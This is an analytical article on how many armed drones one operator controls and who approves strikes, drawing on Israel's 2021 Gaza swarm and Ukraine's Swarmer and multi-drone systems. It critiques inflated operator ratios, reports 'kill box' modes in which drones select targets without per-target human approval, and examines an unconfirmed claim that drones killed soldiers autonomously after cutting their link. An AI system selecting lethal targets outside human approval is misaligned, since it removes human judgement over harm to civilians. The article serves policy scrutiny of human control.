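# One operator, many drones: the battlefield evidence from Gaza and Ukraine

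## What counts as a swarm, and what counts as one person controlling it

A military drone is an aircraft that flies without a crew on board but is still run by someone on the ground. In 2019 each aircraft normally had at least one operator, according to the survey of US military programmes in *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering and operations. Software now lets one person at one screen send out several drones, which handle much of the flying, and sometimes part of the attack, without further instructions. Israel reported using drone swarms in Gaza in May 2021, and Ukrainian units have flown groups of drones under shared software, such as that of the company Swarmer, since 2024. Both cases come up in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states disagree about how much human control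 such weapons require.

Much of that disagreement depends on what the operator actually decides, which the headline figures don't show. When an army or a manufacturer reports that one person controls ten armed drones, that person may choose every target, mark an area for the software to search for targets, or only watch, with a button that stops the attack. "One operator, ten drones" fairly describes all three arrangements, though they are vastly different forms of human control.

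### Mass launches, multi-drone control and swarms

Artem Veselov's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war. Veselov objects that writers apply it to any large raid, including Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shaheds, cheap one-way drones that generally follow routes loaded before take-off. A hundred Shaheds launched together make a large salvo, but he saw no public evidence that they divide up targets in flight or take over one another's tasks after losses. Even drones that close in from several sides at once may only be following plans synchronised in advance.

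A mass launch of this kind needs no operator once the drones are in the air. In multi-drone control, by contrast, one person runs several drones from one interface, whether or not the drones coordinate with each other. Verbruggen (2021) pointed out in *Drone swarms* that a single application can send commands to many drones at once even if the drones don't communicate with each other. She also argued, three months before the Israeli operation, that no true swarm had yet appeared on a battlefield.

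A drone swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that exchange data and divide tasks among themselves. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, uses a similar working definition, under which robots are a swarm if they coordinate their actions towards a common goal. It acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, and reports that some experts would call two robots a swarm while others want at least forty. Size is a poor guide in any case. The 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm, because an external computer directed each one individually.

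"Multi-drone control" describes the link between a person and the drones, and "swarm" describes the links among the drones. Both terms apply when one operator runs a swarm. The distinction matters because some definitions of a swarm already assume something about control. Veselov, for example, defines a swarm as a group of autonomous systems on a common mission "with limited human control", which rules out full control of a swarm whatever the operator does. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* also confuses the two questions, by treating a drone's ability to recognise a target by itself as the threshold at which a mass launch becomes something more. A single drone could have that ability with no other drone nearby.

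Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that an observer who does not know the algorithms can hardly distinguish a swarm from a large group of drones that do not cooperate. Video of six drones converging on a building is therefore weak evidence of a swarm, and it does not show who chose the building.

### The steps of a strike

To see what an operator decides, it helps to break a strike into steps:

1. Find: a sensor picks up something that may be a target.
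2. Identify: a person or a program works out what the thing is.
3. Select: a person or a program singles it out as the thing to hit.
4. Approve: a person allows the use of force.
5. Engage: the drone fires, drops its charge or dives.

Software can carry out every step except approval, which is by definition a human decision. But approval does not have to be the fourth step, and most of the argument about human control is about where in the sequence it comes.

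In a hypothetical mission, an operator sends three armed drones over a wood where the enemy may have hidden rocket launchers mounted on lorries. The drones exchange data and divide the search among themselves, so they form a swarm in the strict sense, and one person controls all three.

An operator may approve each target while software decides which drone attacks. For example, a drone finds a lorry, the software labels it a launcher, and the operator studies the picture and allows or refuses the strike. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe this division of labour, in which a human picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm works out which unit should strike from factors such as distance and payload. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, classes a weapon of this kind as semi-autonomous,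 even if software finds, tracks and ranks the candidates, provided that the operator keeps the decision to select. But an operator who approves a target two seconds after a blurred image appears has exercised very little judgement.

Now suppose the operator approves an area. Before launch, they draw a box round the wood, allow attacks on any rocket launcher inside it for the next hour, and leave the rest to the software. Approval is now first on the list, and nobody looks again. If a farmer drives a lorry full of pipes into the wood after twenty minutes, only the recognition software can prevent a strike on him.

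Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that when the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, its planners asked for a flight plan for each drone and had to get used to needing a box instead. They add that fighter pilots on search missions have long worked within boxes too. But a pilot looks at what is in the box before anyone attacks it. When an operator approves an area for armed drones, a program does this checking instead. The American directive reflects this difference. If an operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, the weapon remains semi-autonomous. A general class of target does not qualify, so approving "any rocket launcher in the wood" makes the three drones an autonomous weapon system.

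Approval of a target can turn into something very like approval of an area without any new human decision. Noah Tan imagined such a case in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written in July 2026 while the Pentagon was under orders to review the directive. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The commander approved a specific group, but software would now have to decide which tanks count as members of it.

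In the remaining form, the operator approves the whole mission at launch and can then only call off attacks. Each drone that selects a lorry shows it to the operator with a countdown of, say, ten seconds, and strikes unless the operator cancels. The directive's term for this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Many writers describe the human as "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the human must consent to each attack. With one drone, ten seconds may allow a real check, but if all three countdowns start together, the operator has little more than three seconds for each. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that they are effectively "out of the loop". If the radio link breaks, a drone that needs consent for each strike will not attack, whereas one that the operator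 can only veto will go ahead unless its designers have programmed it to abort when it loses contact.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli would object that this focuses too much on the operator. Before the operator sees anything, analysts, planners and commanders have chosen the objective, the weapon and the conditions for its use. That is right, so a strike approved only by area is still under some human control. But even a careful commander cannot know in advance what will drive into the wood twenty minutes after launch.

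### What an operator ratio counts

An operator ratio is the number of drones per human operator. Suppose a larger version of the mission has ten drones in the air, four carrying explosives and six carrying cameras or radio relays. One person sits at the screen, and four others launch the drones, change batteries and watch the radio links. The unit can truthfully report a ratio of ten to one. If it counts only armed drones, the ratio is four to one, and if it counts the whole crew, it is two drones per person. The number that matters most for strike approval is how many drones need a decision at the same moment, and none of these ratios measures it. That number may be zero for most of the flight, then rise to three when three drones find lorries within ten seconds of each other.

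Reports of how many robots one person controls can easily leave out the rest of the crew. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment in November 2021 in which one user controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. It was part of OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Over the course of the programme, the human team sorted itself into five roles: a commander who set the plan but did not direct the robots, the operator, an engineer who watched the network and the robots' condition, a field operations officer, and support staff who deployed and recovered the vehicles. Each role was about as much work as one person could handle without overload. The ratio of 174 to one therefore includes only the person giving the robots orders, not the rest of the crew. One expert whom Ekelhof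 and Persi Paoli interviewed compared the entire crew of one system with only the operator of another. He contrasted the Predator, an older drone that can take up to 168 people to keep in the air for 24 hours, with a swarm that would need one person.

How many drones can one person manage, then? Researchers estimate it with a measure that they call fan-out. If NT is the time for which an operator can safely neglect a robot, and IT the time that each interaction with it takes, then

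fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

A drone that needs five seconds of attention after every 55 seconds of neglect gives a fan-out of 60/5, or twelve drones per operator. If each interaction takes thirty seconds because the operator has to examine a possible target, the same drone gives a fan-out of 85/30, which is fewer than three. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators managed between eight and twelve robots, and conclude that larger numbers require commands to the group. In their system, the operator can order an overhead scan of an area, and the software divides up the airspace and sends the robots. This saves a great deal of time on movement but none on examining targets, so anyone who wants a very high ratio in an attack with many targets is under pressure to approve areas rather than individual targets.

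Fan-out is also an average, and operators get into trouble when their workload peaks. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of a swarm commander from another team in the final OFFSET exercise. The commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. This shows that one person can keep a hundred robots working, but not that an overloaded person can judge targets well. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for drone fleets, explains that as a fleet grows, operators must keep switching between single drones and the whole mission, and can lose track of the situation. In combat, drones can also be lost suddenly, and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) notes that researchers still understand little about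 how such changes in number affect the operator.

A ratio should also be reported with the setting in which it was achieved. The combat deployments that Veselov referred to in August 2026 coordinated three, eight or at most twenty-five systems. The figures of 100 and 174 come from exercises against mock enemies on American training grounds. Design targets and sales claims are higher still. OFFSET aimed for 250 robots, but Taranta and colleagues never reached that number in an official field experiment, which they attribute to logistics. A combat ratio of eight to one may well be more impressive than a test ratio of 174 to one, but the test ratio cannot be presented as a combat result.

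### What the sources can establish

Evidence about such operations comes mostly from military statements, soldiers, manufacturers and the press. A military statement can show that an army acknowledges using a system and how it wants to describe the human role. It seldom gives enough detail to check this description, and the army has reasons to advertise its technology and to stress its control over it. Soldiers who flew the drones are the best witnesses to what appeared on the screen and who operated the controls, but they know only their own unit. If they speak anonymously, other reporters cannot easily go back to them. Named soldiers are easier to check, but they usually speak with their superiors' permission.

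Manufacturers know best what their software can do, but they are less reliable sources on what users let it do, and Tan adds that defence contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", yet in 2023 its chief executive told an interviewer that the operator still made the final decision on whether to attack. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the same drone can run under either form of approval. It is also hard to establish from outside how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya, because its specifications show only what it can do. A 2021 UN report described its possible use there against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts inferred that it had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a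 human operator carries out the strikes.

Press reports are often the only public account of an operation, and a good reporter who has watched it, or has questioned several participants separately, may offer better evidence than any official release. Second-hand reports are less reliable because qualifications drop out as a finding passes from one writer to the next. They can drop out as early as the first news release. Oregon State University's release on the study by Adams and colleagues announced that one person could supervise more than 100 robots without "an undue workload", but according to the study's abstract, the commander's workload frequently crossed the overload threshold.

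## Israel's drone swarms in Gaza in 2021

In May 2021 Israel fought an eleven-day war in Gaza against Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells into Israel. The two groups had hidden many of their launchers underground, some in schoolyards and gardens. To help find them, a company of Israeli paratroopers sent groups of small four-rotor drones across the border. In July its commander told the press that the company had flown more than thirty sorties with "drone swarms". Most other accounts of the operation rely on his interview and a few other articles. None of these sources identifies who approved the strikes, and the only ratio of operators to drones in circulation is unsourced.

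### How the operation became public

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) at first kept this use of drones secret, then allowed the press to publish some details. The earliest detailed account appears to be *IDF Debuts Drone Swarms to Seek and Attack Hidden Targets* (Eshel, 2021), an article on the trade site Defense Update with the date 13 June in its web address. New Scientist followed on 30 June, according to Zhao (2021), a reporter for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The commander's interview appeared on the Israeli news site Walla. *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (Gross, 2021), published in The Times of Israel on 10 July, quoted from the interview and included what the newspaper had learned during the war.

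The commander is the best witness of the three because he was describing his own company, though he had every reason to praise it. Eshel gives far more detail about equipment and procedure but names no witness and gets at least one date wrong. According to Defense Update, the company went into action on 6 May, "as the fighting in the south erupted", but the fighting began on 10 May. The earlier date is probably not a misprint, because Eshel also says the war lasted fifteen days, which is about right counting from 6 May to the ceasefire on 21 May. Zhao repeated the date without comment, although in the same article he cited New Scientist as placing the swarm's use in mid-May.

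### The company and its drones

For security reasons, Walla could identify the commander only by his rank and first initial, as Major "Mem". His company belonged to the Paratroopers Brigade, and its existence had been secret until then. It used ideas developed by the Ghost Unit, which tests new tactics for the army. According to Defense Update, the army had converted the company from a mortar support company into a "seek-and-destroy" company. Mem said his soldiers had trained for a year, and he treated Gaza as a trial run for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

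The arms manufacturer Elbit Systems supplied the drones and worked with the army company to improve them during the fighting. Israel did not name the model. Eshel describes Elbit's THOR, a quiet quadcopter that can stay up for 75 minutes, fly ten kilometres from its operator and carry three kilograms, including a day and night camera. StrategyPage (2021), an American military news site, judged that the swarm "probably" consisted of THORs. The THOR's range makes this plausible, since the targets lay several kilometres inside Gaza, but it remains a guess. The THOR's payload limit also does not establish whether any drone in the swarm carried explosives.

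The figure of thirty sorties does not establish the operator ratio either. Mem spoke of sorties "with the drone swarms", so he was presumably counting flights by whole groups. In the passages that Gross quotes, he did not say how many drones were in a group or how many soldiers flew them.

### From search to strike

In Gross's account, small groups of quadcopters hovered over southern Gaza, and each drone monitored its own patch of ground. When a rocket or mortar launch revealed a site, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked it. This fits Mem's description of swarms that "collected precise intelligence and assisted other drones to carry out attacks".

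In Eshel's version, which has more steps, the drones located fighters and equipment in towns and dense vegetation and designated targets. The company's command post assessed these targets, the unit struck the ones selected, and drones then checked the damage. The sequence took minutes. The army's command network, Torch 750, supported the process by comparing the drones' pictures with intercepted communications and other intelligence. It also had tools for spotting anomalies that might indicate a hidden target.

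The two versions differ greatly in how much a person has to judge. A rocket rising from a garden is strong evidence of a launcher there, so the target is nearly identified before anyone looks at a screen. Someone has to interpret an anomaly in a set of images, and if software picked it out, the soldier at the command post was checking a program's suggestion. Even identifying a launcher with certainty does not show whether there are civilians in the garden.

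It is also unclear which weapons carried out the strikes. Mem mentioned other drones, while Gross mentioned armed aircraft and ground-based units. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, wrote of mortars and ground-based missiles in Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021). All of them may be right if the army used different weapons on different targets. Eshel adds that companies of this kind can use Iron Sting, a guided mortar bomb, but he does not say that this company fired it in May 2021. He writes that the swarms carried out the entire sequence, including the strike. This is hard to reconcile with Mem's account unless "swarm" also includes the armed drones that the searching drones assisted.

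The assessment at the command post is the most specific detail about approval in any of these accounts. It suggests that people were involved between the search and the strike, but Eshel does not say who made the assessment, whether that person could refuse a strike, or whether they looked at targets one at a time or in batches. He does explain that a request for fire could take hours to pass up through the levels of command, by which time the target might have gone, so the army's new concept gave company commanders the authority to order and approve attacks themselves. If the army followed this concept in Gaza, Mem may have approved many of the strikes, although strikes by the air force may have needed someone else's consent.

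In the Modern War Institute's *A case study on integrating tactical drones: Israel*, Chávez and Swed describe the Ghost Unit's method as a progression from identification to targeting, authorisation and "elimination". Authorisation was therefore a separate step in the unit from which Mem's company took its ideas. Chávez and Swed do not say who gave it or how many targets it covered.

Defense Update reports dozens of targets destroyed in over thirty missions, or perhaps one to three per mission. At that rate a person could have examined each target separately, and nothing suggests that the number of targets forced the company to approve whole areas. But the average doesn't show whether several launches occurred in the same minute, which would have put far more pressure on whoever was deciding.

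### How the story grew

Retellings of the New Scientist report soon left out the human steps. Zhao's summary says the army used the swarm to locate, identify and attack Hamas. Fox News wrote that the IDF had used artificial intelligence "to identify and strike targets". Neither passage mentions a command post or the other weapons that carried out attacks.

Some retellings changed who had said what. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* placed Mem in the Ghost Unit and attributed to him the claim that the drones could even direct airstrikes. In Gross's article, that claim appears in the line under the headline and is not attributed to Mem. Soldiers who "direct" an airstrike are often just guiding an aircraft to its target, but a reader could easily think the drones ordered the attack.

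The most extreme account is in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the entry, *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), "fully autonomous" drones identified and attacked targets without human intervention after launch, and killed numerous militants. An AI system generated this summary, and the page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official view. Mem's quoted words support none of these claims, and they suggest that the drones did not carry out the attacks themselves. Kallenborn found no indication that the swarm had selected whom to kill without human input. He was calling for new international rules on swarms at the time, so he had little reason to play down what this one had done.

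The operator ratio comes from a StrategyPage article of 4 August 2021, which reported that Israel had confirmed using a system in which one person controls a swarm of "dozens or more quadcopters". The article cited no Israeli statement confirming this and acknowledged that Israel had released few details of the drones or the software. Even if the figure is right, it applies to searching, where the operator tells the swarm where to go, where to look and for how long. Citing it as evidence that one soldier controlled dozens of attacking drones overstates what StrategyPage reported.

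Other writers have conflated the swarm with software that recommends targets. The IDF called the 2021 war its "first AI war" after programs had helped analysts search satellite and aerial images for launchers, and IFLScience's *First AI war: Israel used world's first AI-guided swarm of combat drones* mentions the swarm and this data analysis in a single sentence. The systems that journalists have linked to Israeli targeting in Gaza since 2023, such as Lavender, search stored intelligence to suggest whom or what to attack and, unlike the swarm, don't fly anything. The IDF disputes that description of Lavender, which it called "simply a database" in a statement quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

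### Was it the first combat swarm?

Kallenborn argued that the Gaza drones were a true swarm because they communicated and made collective decisions about where to go and what to do. He added that there seemed to be only a few of them and that the capability was not particularly sophisticated. The timing supports him, since Verbruggen had found no such case three months earlier.

His evidence is weaker than his conclusion suggests. He relied on press reports, and in RealClearDefense's *Swarm Talk* he acknowledged that "not much is known about the event" while still calling it a true swarm. In *Swarming Drones*, a handbook chapter, he repeated the claim that Israel was first. All three publications present one researcher's reading of the same few reports.

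Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert whom Gross interviewed, called the operation a significant milestone but said it was unclear whether these were the first attacks by a drone swarm. He did say that this was one of the first times Israel had officially acknowledged using one. Another army, or Israel itself, could have used one earlier without disclosing it.

It is also unclear whether the Gaza drones should be called a swarm. Gross, drawing on Inbar, counts the hundreds of drones in Israel's 2018 Independence Day light show as a proper swarm, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli excluded the Olympic light show. By their standard, the Gaza drones qualify only if they coordinated among themselves. The most concrete detail available is that each drone watched its own patch of ground, but an operator could have assigned the patches before take-off. A drone taking over its neighbour's patch when the neighbour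 ran low on battery would be much stronger evidence, but none of the accounts describes this. Gross and Eshel do report that the drones communicated with one another or shared a network. The operation may well have been the first publicly acknowledged use of a swarm in combat, but the case for a true swarm rests on general descriptions of what the drones could do.

Conditions in Gaza were also unusually easy. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone swarms are coming to the Middle East and Israel is leading the way* noted that the battlefield was small, Israel controlled the airspace completely, and there was apparently little electronic warfare. An operator can keep approving targets one at a time as long as the radio link holds, so success in Gaza is poor evidence of how the same company would have done against an enemy who jams the link.

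### What Israel has disclosed since

No later Israeli disclosure about the 2021 company's operator ratio or approval procedure has turned up, though one may exist in Hebrew. The closest statement concerns much larger Elbit drones, which carry a computer known as the "server in the sky". The newspaper Haaretz reported on internal IDF documents about these drones in June 2026. According to a summary of that report by the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, *The documents revealed* (2026), the computer identifies and classifies targets, and hands tracking of a target to another drone if clouds block the view. The IDF replied that it uses AI only as an aid and that every strike requires an individual human assessment. If that rule already applied in 2021, it would exclude approval by area alone. But the IDF was answering questions about a different fleet five years later, and it did not say who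 makes the assessment or how long they have.

Figures for how many drones one operator can control have come from manufacturers. Aviv Shapira, chief executive of the Israeli drone maker XTEND, told Hambling (2024), in *Teams Of IDF Drones Work Together In Gaza Combat Missions*, that one operator in Gaza managed a team of three to five drones or robots. Most of the drones hover outside doors and windows as fixed cameras and alert the operator to possible threats, so even a ratio of five to one can mean that the operator flies only one drone at a time. This is a company's claim about its own product, which is not the one Mem's company used. The Israeli defence ministry has also commissioned work on much higher ratios. DRONELIFE reported a $20 million contract for XTEND to develop a system that would let operators control dozens of drones at once.

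Elbit Systems now sells the idea under the name One2Many. Its press release of 9 September, *One2Many* (2026), advertises an operating system called Dominion-X that coordinates "large numbers" of drones and ground robots and includes automatic target recognition. The operator sets a task and the system divides it among the machines, according to NEWSru.co.il's *"Army of robots" becomes a reality* (2026). FUSE, the Elbit business behind the product, has said publicly that a human should still make the final decision to strike, at least at this stage.

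## Ukraine's multi-drone systems: operator ratios and strike approval

The published accounts of Gaza leave out crew size and who approved the strikes. Ukrainian accounts cover both, but most of the figures come from Swarmer, a company that sells software for coordinating other manufacturers' drones. Serhii Kupriienko and Alex Fink founded it in May 2023, and it listed on Nasdaq in March 2026. The founders' public explanations of what the human operator does seem to contradict each other, mainly because the same software can run under different forms of strike approval.

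### Three drones and a crew of three

Most accounts of Swarmer's software in combat are based on The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2 September 2025), which describes a night attack by three drones on a Russian position. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) summarises the article for the news site Ukrainska Pravda. According to this summary, a person marks an area to search and orders the drones to attack once they have located the target. One drone scouts ahead, identifies the target and plots a route. The others are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench, and their software determines when each releases its load.

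*Drone Swarms Go to War*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the software does this. It times each bomber's attack by distance from the target, remaining battery power and available munitions, and the attacks continue until the drones detect that the target has been destroyed. Because the drones divided tasks using shared data, the mission used a drone swarm in the strict sense, though a very small one. None of the reports from Gaza is this specific, although much of the description comes from the seller here too.

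A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight at once, and tests had reached 25. Veselov gave the same three figures for combat deployments, so his 25 is probably a test result.

The operator in these missions works with a planner and a navigator. A typical mission has three drones, or one per crew member, and only two of them are bombers. Even with eight drones, the ratio is below three drones per person. Swarmer says the same work used to take nine people. If that is right, the saving is large, but only from three people per drone to one.

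The crew of three also relies on other people for work that flight software does not do, such as assembling bombs. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare, points out in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare support each Ukrainian operator.

### Hundreds of drones and 100,000 missions

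Reported figures for Swarmer's product are much higher. In an early interview, Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, the company said one pilot could control 10 to 15 drones. According to the interview, the developers had deliberately cut back the first combat version, which worked with only one type of drone. When the company's shares began trading, CBS News' *Wall Street is betting on Ukraine's drone technology* reported that the software lets single pilots control "hundreds of drones at once". Kryzhanivska's (2026) newsletter report *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, based partly on her own interview with the company, says Kupriienko has put the current maximum for one swarm at 690 drones.

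Documented combat use is far below these capacities. Kryzhanivska also reports that Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months preparing its system for operational use on small drones, starting with groups of ten or more. So in spring 2026 the company was still bringing its system into service for groups of ten small attack drones. Kupriienko himself said that cooperative autonomy had not yet become widespread.

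In September 2025 Kupriienko claimed more than 70,000 operations in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*. A year later, Fink and Westlake (2026) wrote in *NATO Drones* that the software had "supported" more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. A mission that uses the software need not be an attack or involve more than one drone, so this total can't be taken as a count of swarm attacks. Ukrainian forces first used the swarm technology to lay mines, about a year before the Journal's article.

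The numbers also make the stronger reading less likely, since reaching 70,000 missions would take 700 units that had each flown a hundred like the officer's. In 2026, Tollast found that Ukraine had not used swarms on any meaningful scale, and thought "single operator, multi-platform" was a better name for the current technology. He and the company can both be right if most of the 100,000 missions were simpler flights.

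Quartr's summary of Swarmer's stock-market filing, *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration filing summary* (2026), does not settle the matter. It repeats the figure of 100,000 missions but counts from 2023 instead of April 2024, and it does not break the missions down by type or number of drones.

### Who approves the strike

Summaries of the Journal's article disagree about when a human approved the strike. In Cherevko's version, the operator orders the attack before the drones have found anything, so the approval covers an area. The Decoder, a technology news site, also says that the operator marks the area and the drones then determine the timing and method of the strike. But according to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the reconnaissance drone sends back video with targets marked on it and the operator orders strikes on that basis, so a person has at least seen the targets before the bombers hit them.

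The article's best-known quotation, "You set the target and they do the rest", fits either version, because a "target" may be a trench on a screen or a rectangle on a map. It is also unclear who said it. *Drone Swarms Go to War* attributes it to the officer, while SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* attributes almost the same words to Kupriienko. The quotation would be better evidence if it came from the officer, because he was describing missions his own unit had flown.

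Fink's account is much more definite. In the article with Westlake, the operator studies the information from the drones, "confirms the target, and makes the final decision on whether to engage". But Fink and Westlake ask the reader to picture a Ukrainian command centre, so the passage illustrates how the system should work and doesn't report a particular strike. Fink was also trying to persuade NATO to adopt such systems, and NATO governments would want to hear that a person makes the decision.

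Kupriienko gave Kryzhanivska a different example, in which ten drones are assigned to find and strike tanks or electronic warfare systems in a designated area, which he calls a "kill box". Whoever assigns the task must make sure the area has no civilians, but nobody confirms each target. Under the American directive, the ten drones would count as an autonomous weapon system because "tanks" is a general class of target.

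Both accounts can be accurate because operators can use Swarmer's software in two ways, according to a profile of the company in the aviation publication The Air Current. Against an incoming assault, the operator can pick targets on a video screen and leave the drones to engage them. If the operator is confident that an area contains no civilians or friendly forces, they can instead draw a kill box on a map and let the drones select targets inside it.

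The statements can all be true of the product, but not of the same strike. When an operator uses a kill box, Fink's sentence is true only if the "target" that the operator confirms is the box itself. None of these sources reports how often Ukrainian units use each method, or which one the officer's unit used in its hundred missions, so the Swarmer evidence does not show whether humans approve every target.

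The headline of Kryzhanivska's interview, "Our Goal Is to Replace All UAV Operators", refers to piloting. Kupriienko wants to relieve the operator of managing each drone, while the person who sets the task remains responsible for the result. He compares this to firing a Grad, which launches salvoes of rockets into an area. The comparison is partly fair. An officer who orders a Grad salvo does not inspect every point of impact either, and drones that attack only what they recognise as tanks might well do less harm than rockets that hit whatever is there. But rockets land soon after the order, whereas drones can keep searching long after the officer last checked the area for civilians. Holding the officer responsible for mistakes does not give them any new way to notice them.

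It is also unclear how far an operator can intervene after launch. Kupriienko has said that an operator can intervene when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". Yet *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the operator can abort a mission, and Mind.ua's interview describes a "big red button" that brings a drone home. Perhaps Kupriienko meant that an operator cannot correct individual drones in a swarm but could still call off the whole attack. Even then, the operator in the Journal's account can transmit to the drones only once a minute, so a bomber could release its load before the order to stop is sent.

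The most extreme claim about strike approval in Ukraine is that ten drones killed Russian soldiers without a human approving the individual attacks. Gerald Mako examines it in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, the drones cut their communications link during a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and searched for targets with onboard AI. The report, which became public only in June 2026, does not name Swarmer. Ten drones would be an unusually large group for that date, since the typical Swarmer mission a year later used three. The claim may be true, but Kokhanovskyy is its only source so far, and Ukraine has not confirmed it.

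### One pilot and five bombers

Ukrainian units have reached higher ratios by automating the journey and using a pilot only for the last few minutes. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, the bomber unit Lasar's Group assigns up to five heavy drones to one pilot. The targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Route-planning software now handles the transit, so a mass raid no longer needs a pilot for every drone. The pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike.

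The five-to-one ratio counts the bombers assigned to the pilot, who normally handles one at a time. This is multi-drone control, and nothing in the report shows that the bombers exchange data or divide tasks, so there is no reason to call them a swarm. Human control over strike approval is stronger here than in a three-drone swarm in a kill box, because the pilot attends to every strike.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes the same pattern for cargo. The operator specifies an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion doubled its deliveries within a month.

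The ministry does not say how many drones each operator had, or whether the battalion also received more drones that month. Cargo flights also need no strike approval, and if the operator is distracted during the final approach, the likely result is a lost load of supplies. A unit's ratio with cargo drones therefore cannot be assumed to hold for armed drones.

Both arrangements depend on the drones needing the operator at different times. In an invented example, five bombers each fly 25 minutes out and 25 minutes back, and each needs three minutes of the pilot's attention over the target. The fan-out formula gives 53/3, or almost eighteen drones per operator, so five appears easily manageable.

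At a ratio of five bombers to one pilot, whether each strike gets its full three minutes depends on when the bombers arrive. If they arrive three minutes apart, the pilot can handle them in turn, working for fifteen minutes without a break. If all five arrive at once, the work still takes fifteen minutes, but the second bomber has to wait three minutes, the third six, the fourth nine and the fifth twelve. If their batteries allow only five minutes of circling, the pilot can strike with two bombers and the other three must return with their bombs. To strike with all five in the first three minutes, the pilot would have 36 seconds for each.

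A unit can often avoid this by spacing out its launches. But much of the appeal of a mass raid is surprise and numbers, and drones that arrive one by one give the defenders time to deal with each. A defending unit has less control over timing because the enemy chooses when to attack. *Stronger together* (2026), an article on drone swarms, quotes a Ukrainian operator who praised a system called Pasika for stopping massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones. Pasika's drones fly to an area by themselves and circle there until they receive an order to strike targets that the operator has identified. This saves flying time, but a person still has to find the targets.

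### Manpower, jamming and lost links

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and *Stronger together* reports that even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. The Air Current and Euromaidan Press both give the shortage of people as a reason for letting one operator run several drones. The shortage is a good reason to automate flight, but a much weaker one to automate the choice of target. Bomber pilots in Lasar's Group spent most of their time on transit, so the unit could save most of that time and still keep the pilot's role in each strike. Demand seems to fit this reasoning. Andrii Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering makes Pasika, told reporters that 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy was in reconnaissance.

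Automation does not always reduce the number of people needed. Yevhen Lesin, of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, warned in the Euromaidan Press report that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and requires more people.

Jamming affects strike approval more directly, because an operator who has lost the video cannot confirm a target, regardless of how many colleagues are present. This was already an argument for autonomy in 2024, when GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game changing drones* cited an estimate that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time. An official at Brave1, a Ukrainian technology accelerator, thought that AI could raise this to 80 per cent. Fibre-optic cables are only a partial remedy. Sam Bendett, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, told Defense One that radio signals to ground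 robots can be jammed and their cables damaged or cut.

A swarm has two kinds of link, and jamming may affect them differently. The drones talk to each other over short distances, which Cherevko says makes the system less vulnerable to interference. The link back to the operator is usually longer. If only that link fails, the drones can still divide targets among themselves, but nobody can approve one. Fink and Westlake advertise this ability to keep dividing tasks when communications are disrupted, and in the same passage they say the operator makes the final decision. Both claims can be true if the link returns before the strike, or if the operator confirmed the target before the link failed. Otherwise the drones must either hold fire or act on an earlier, broader approval.

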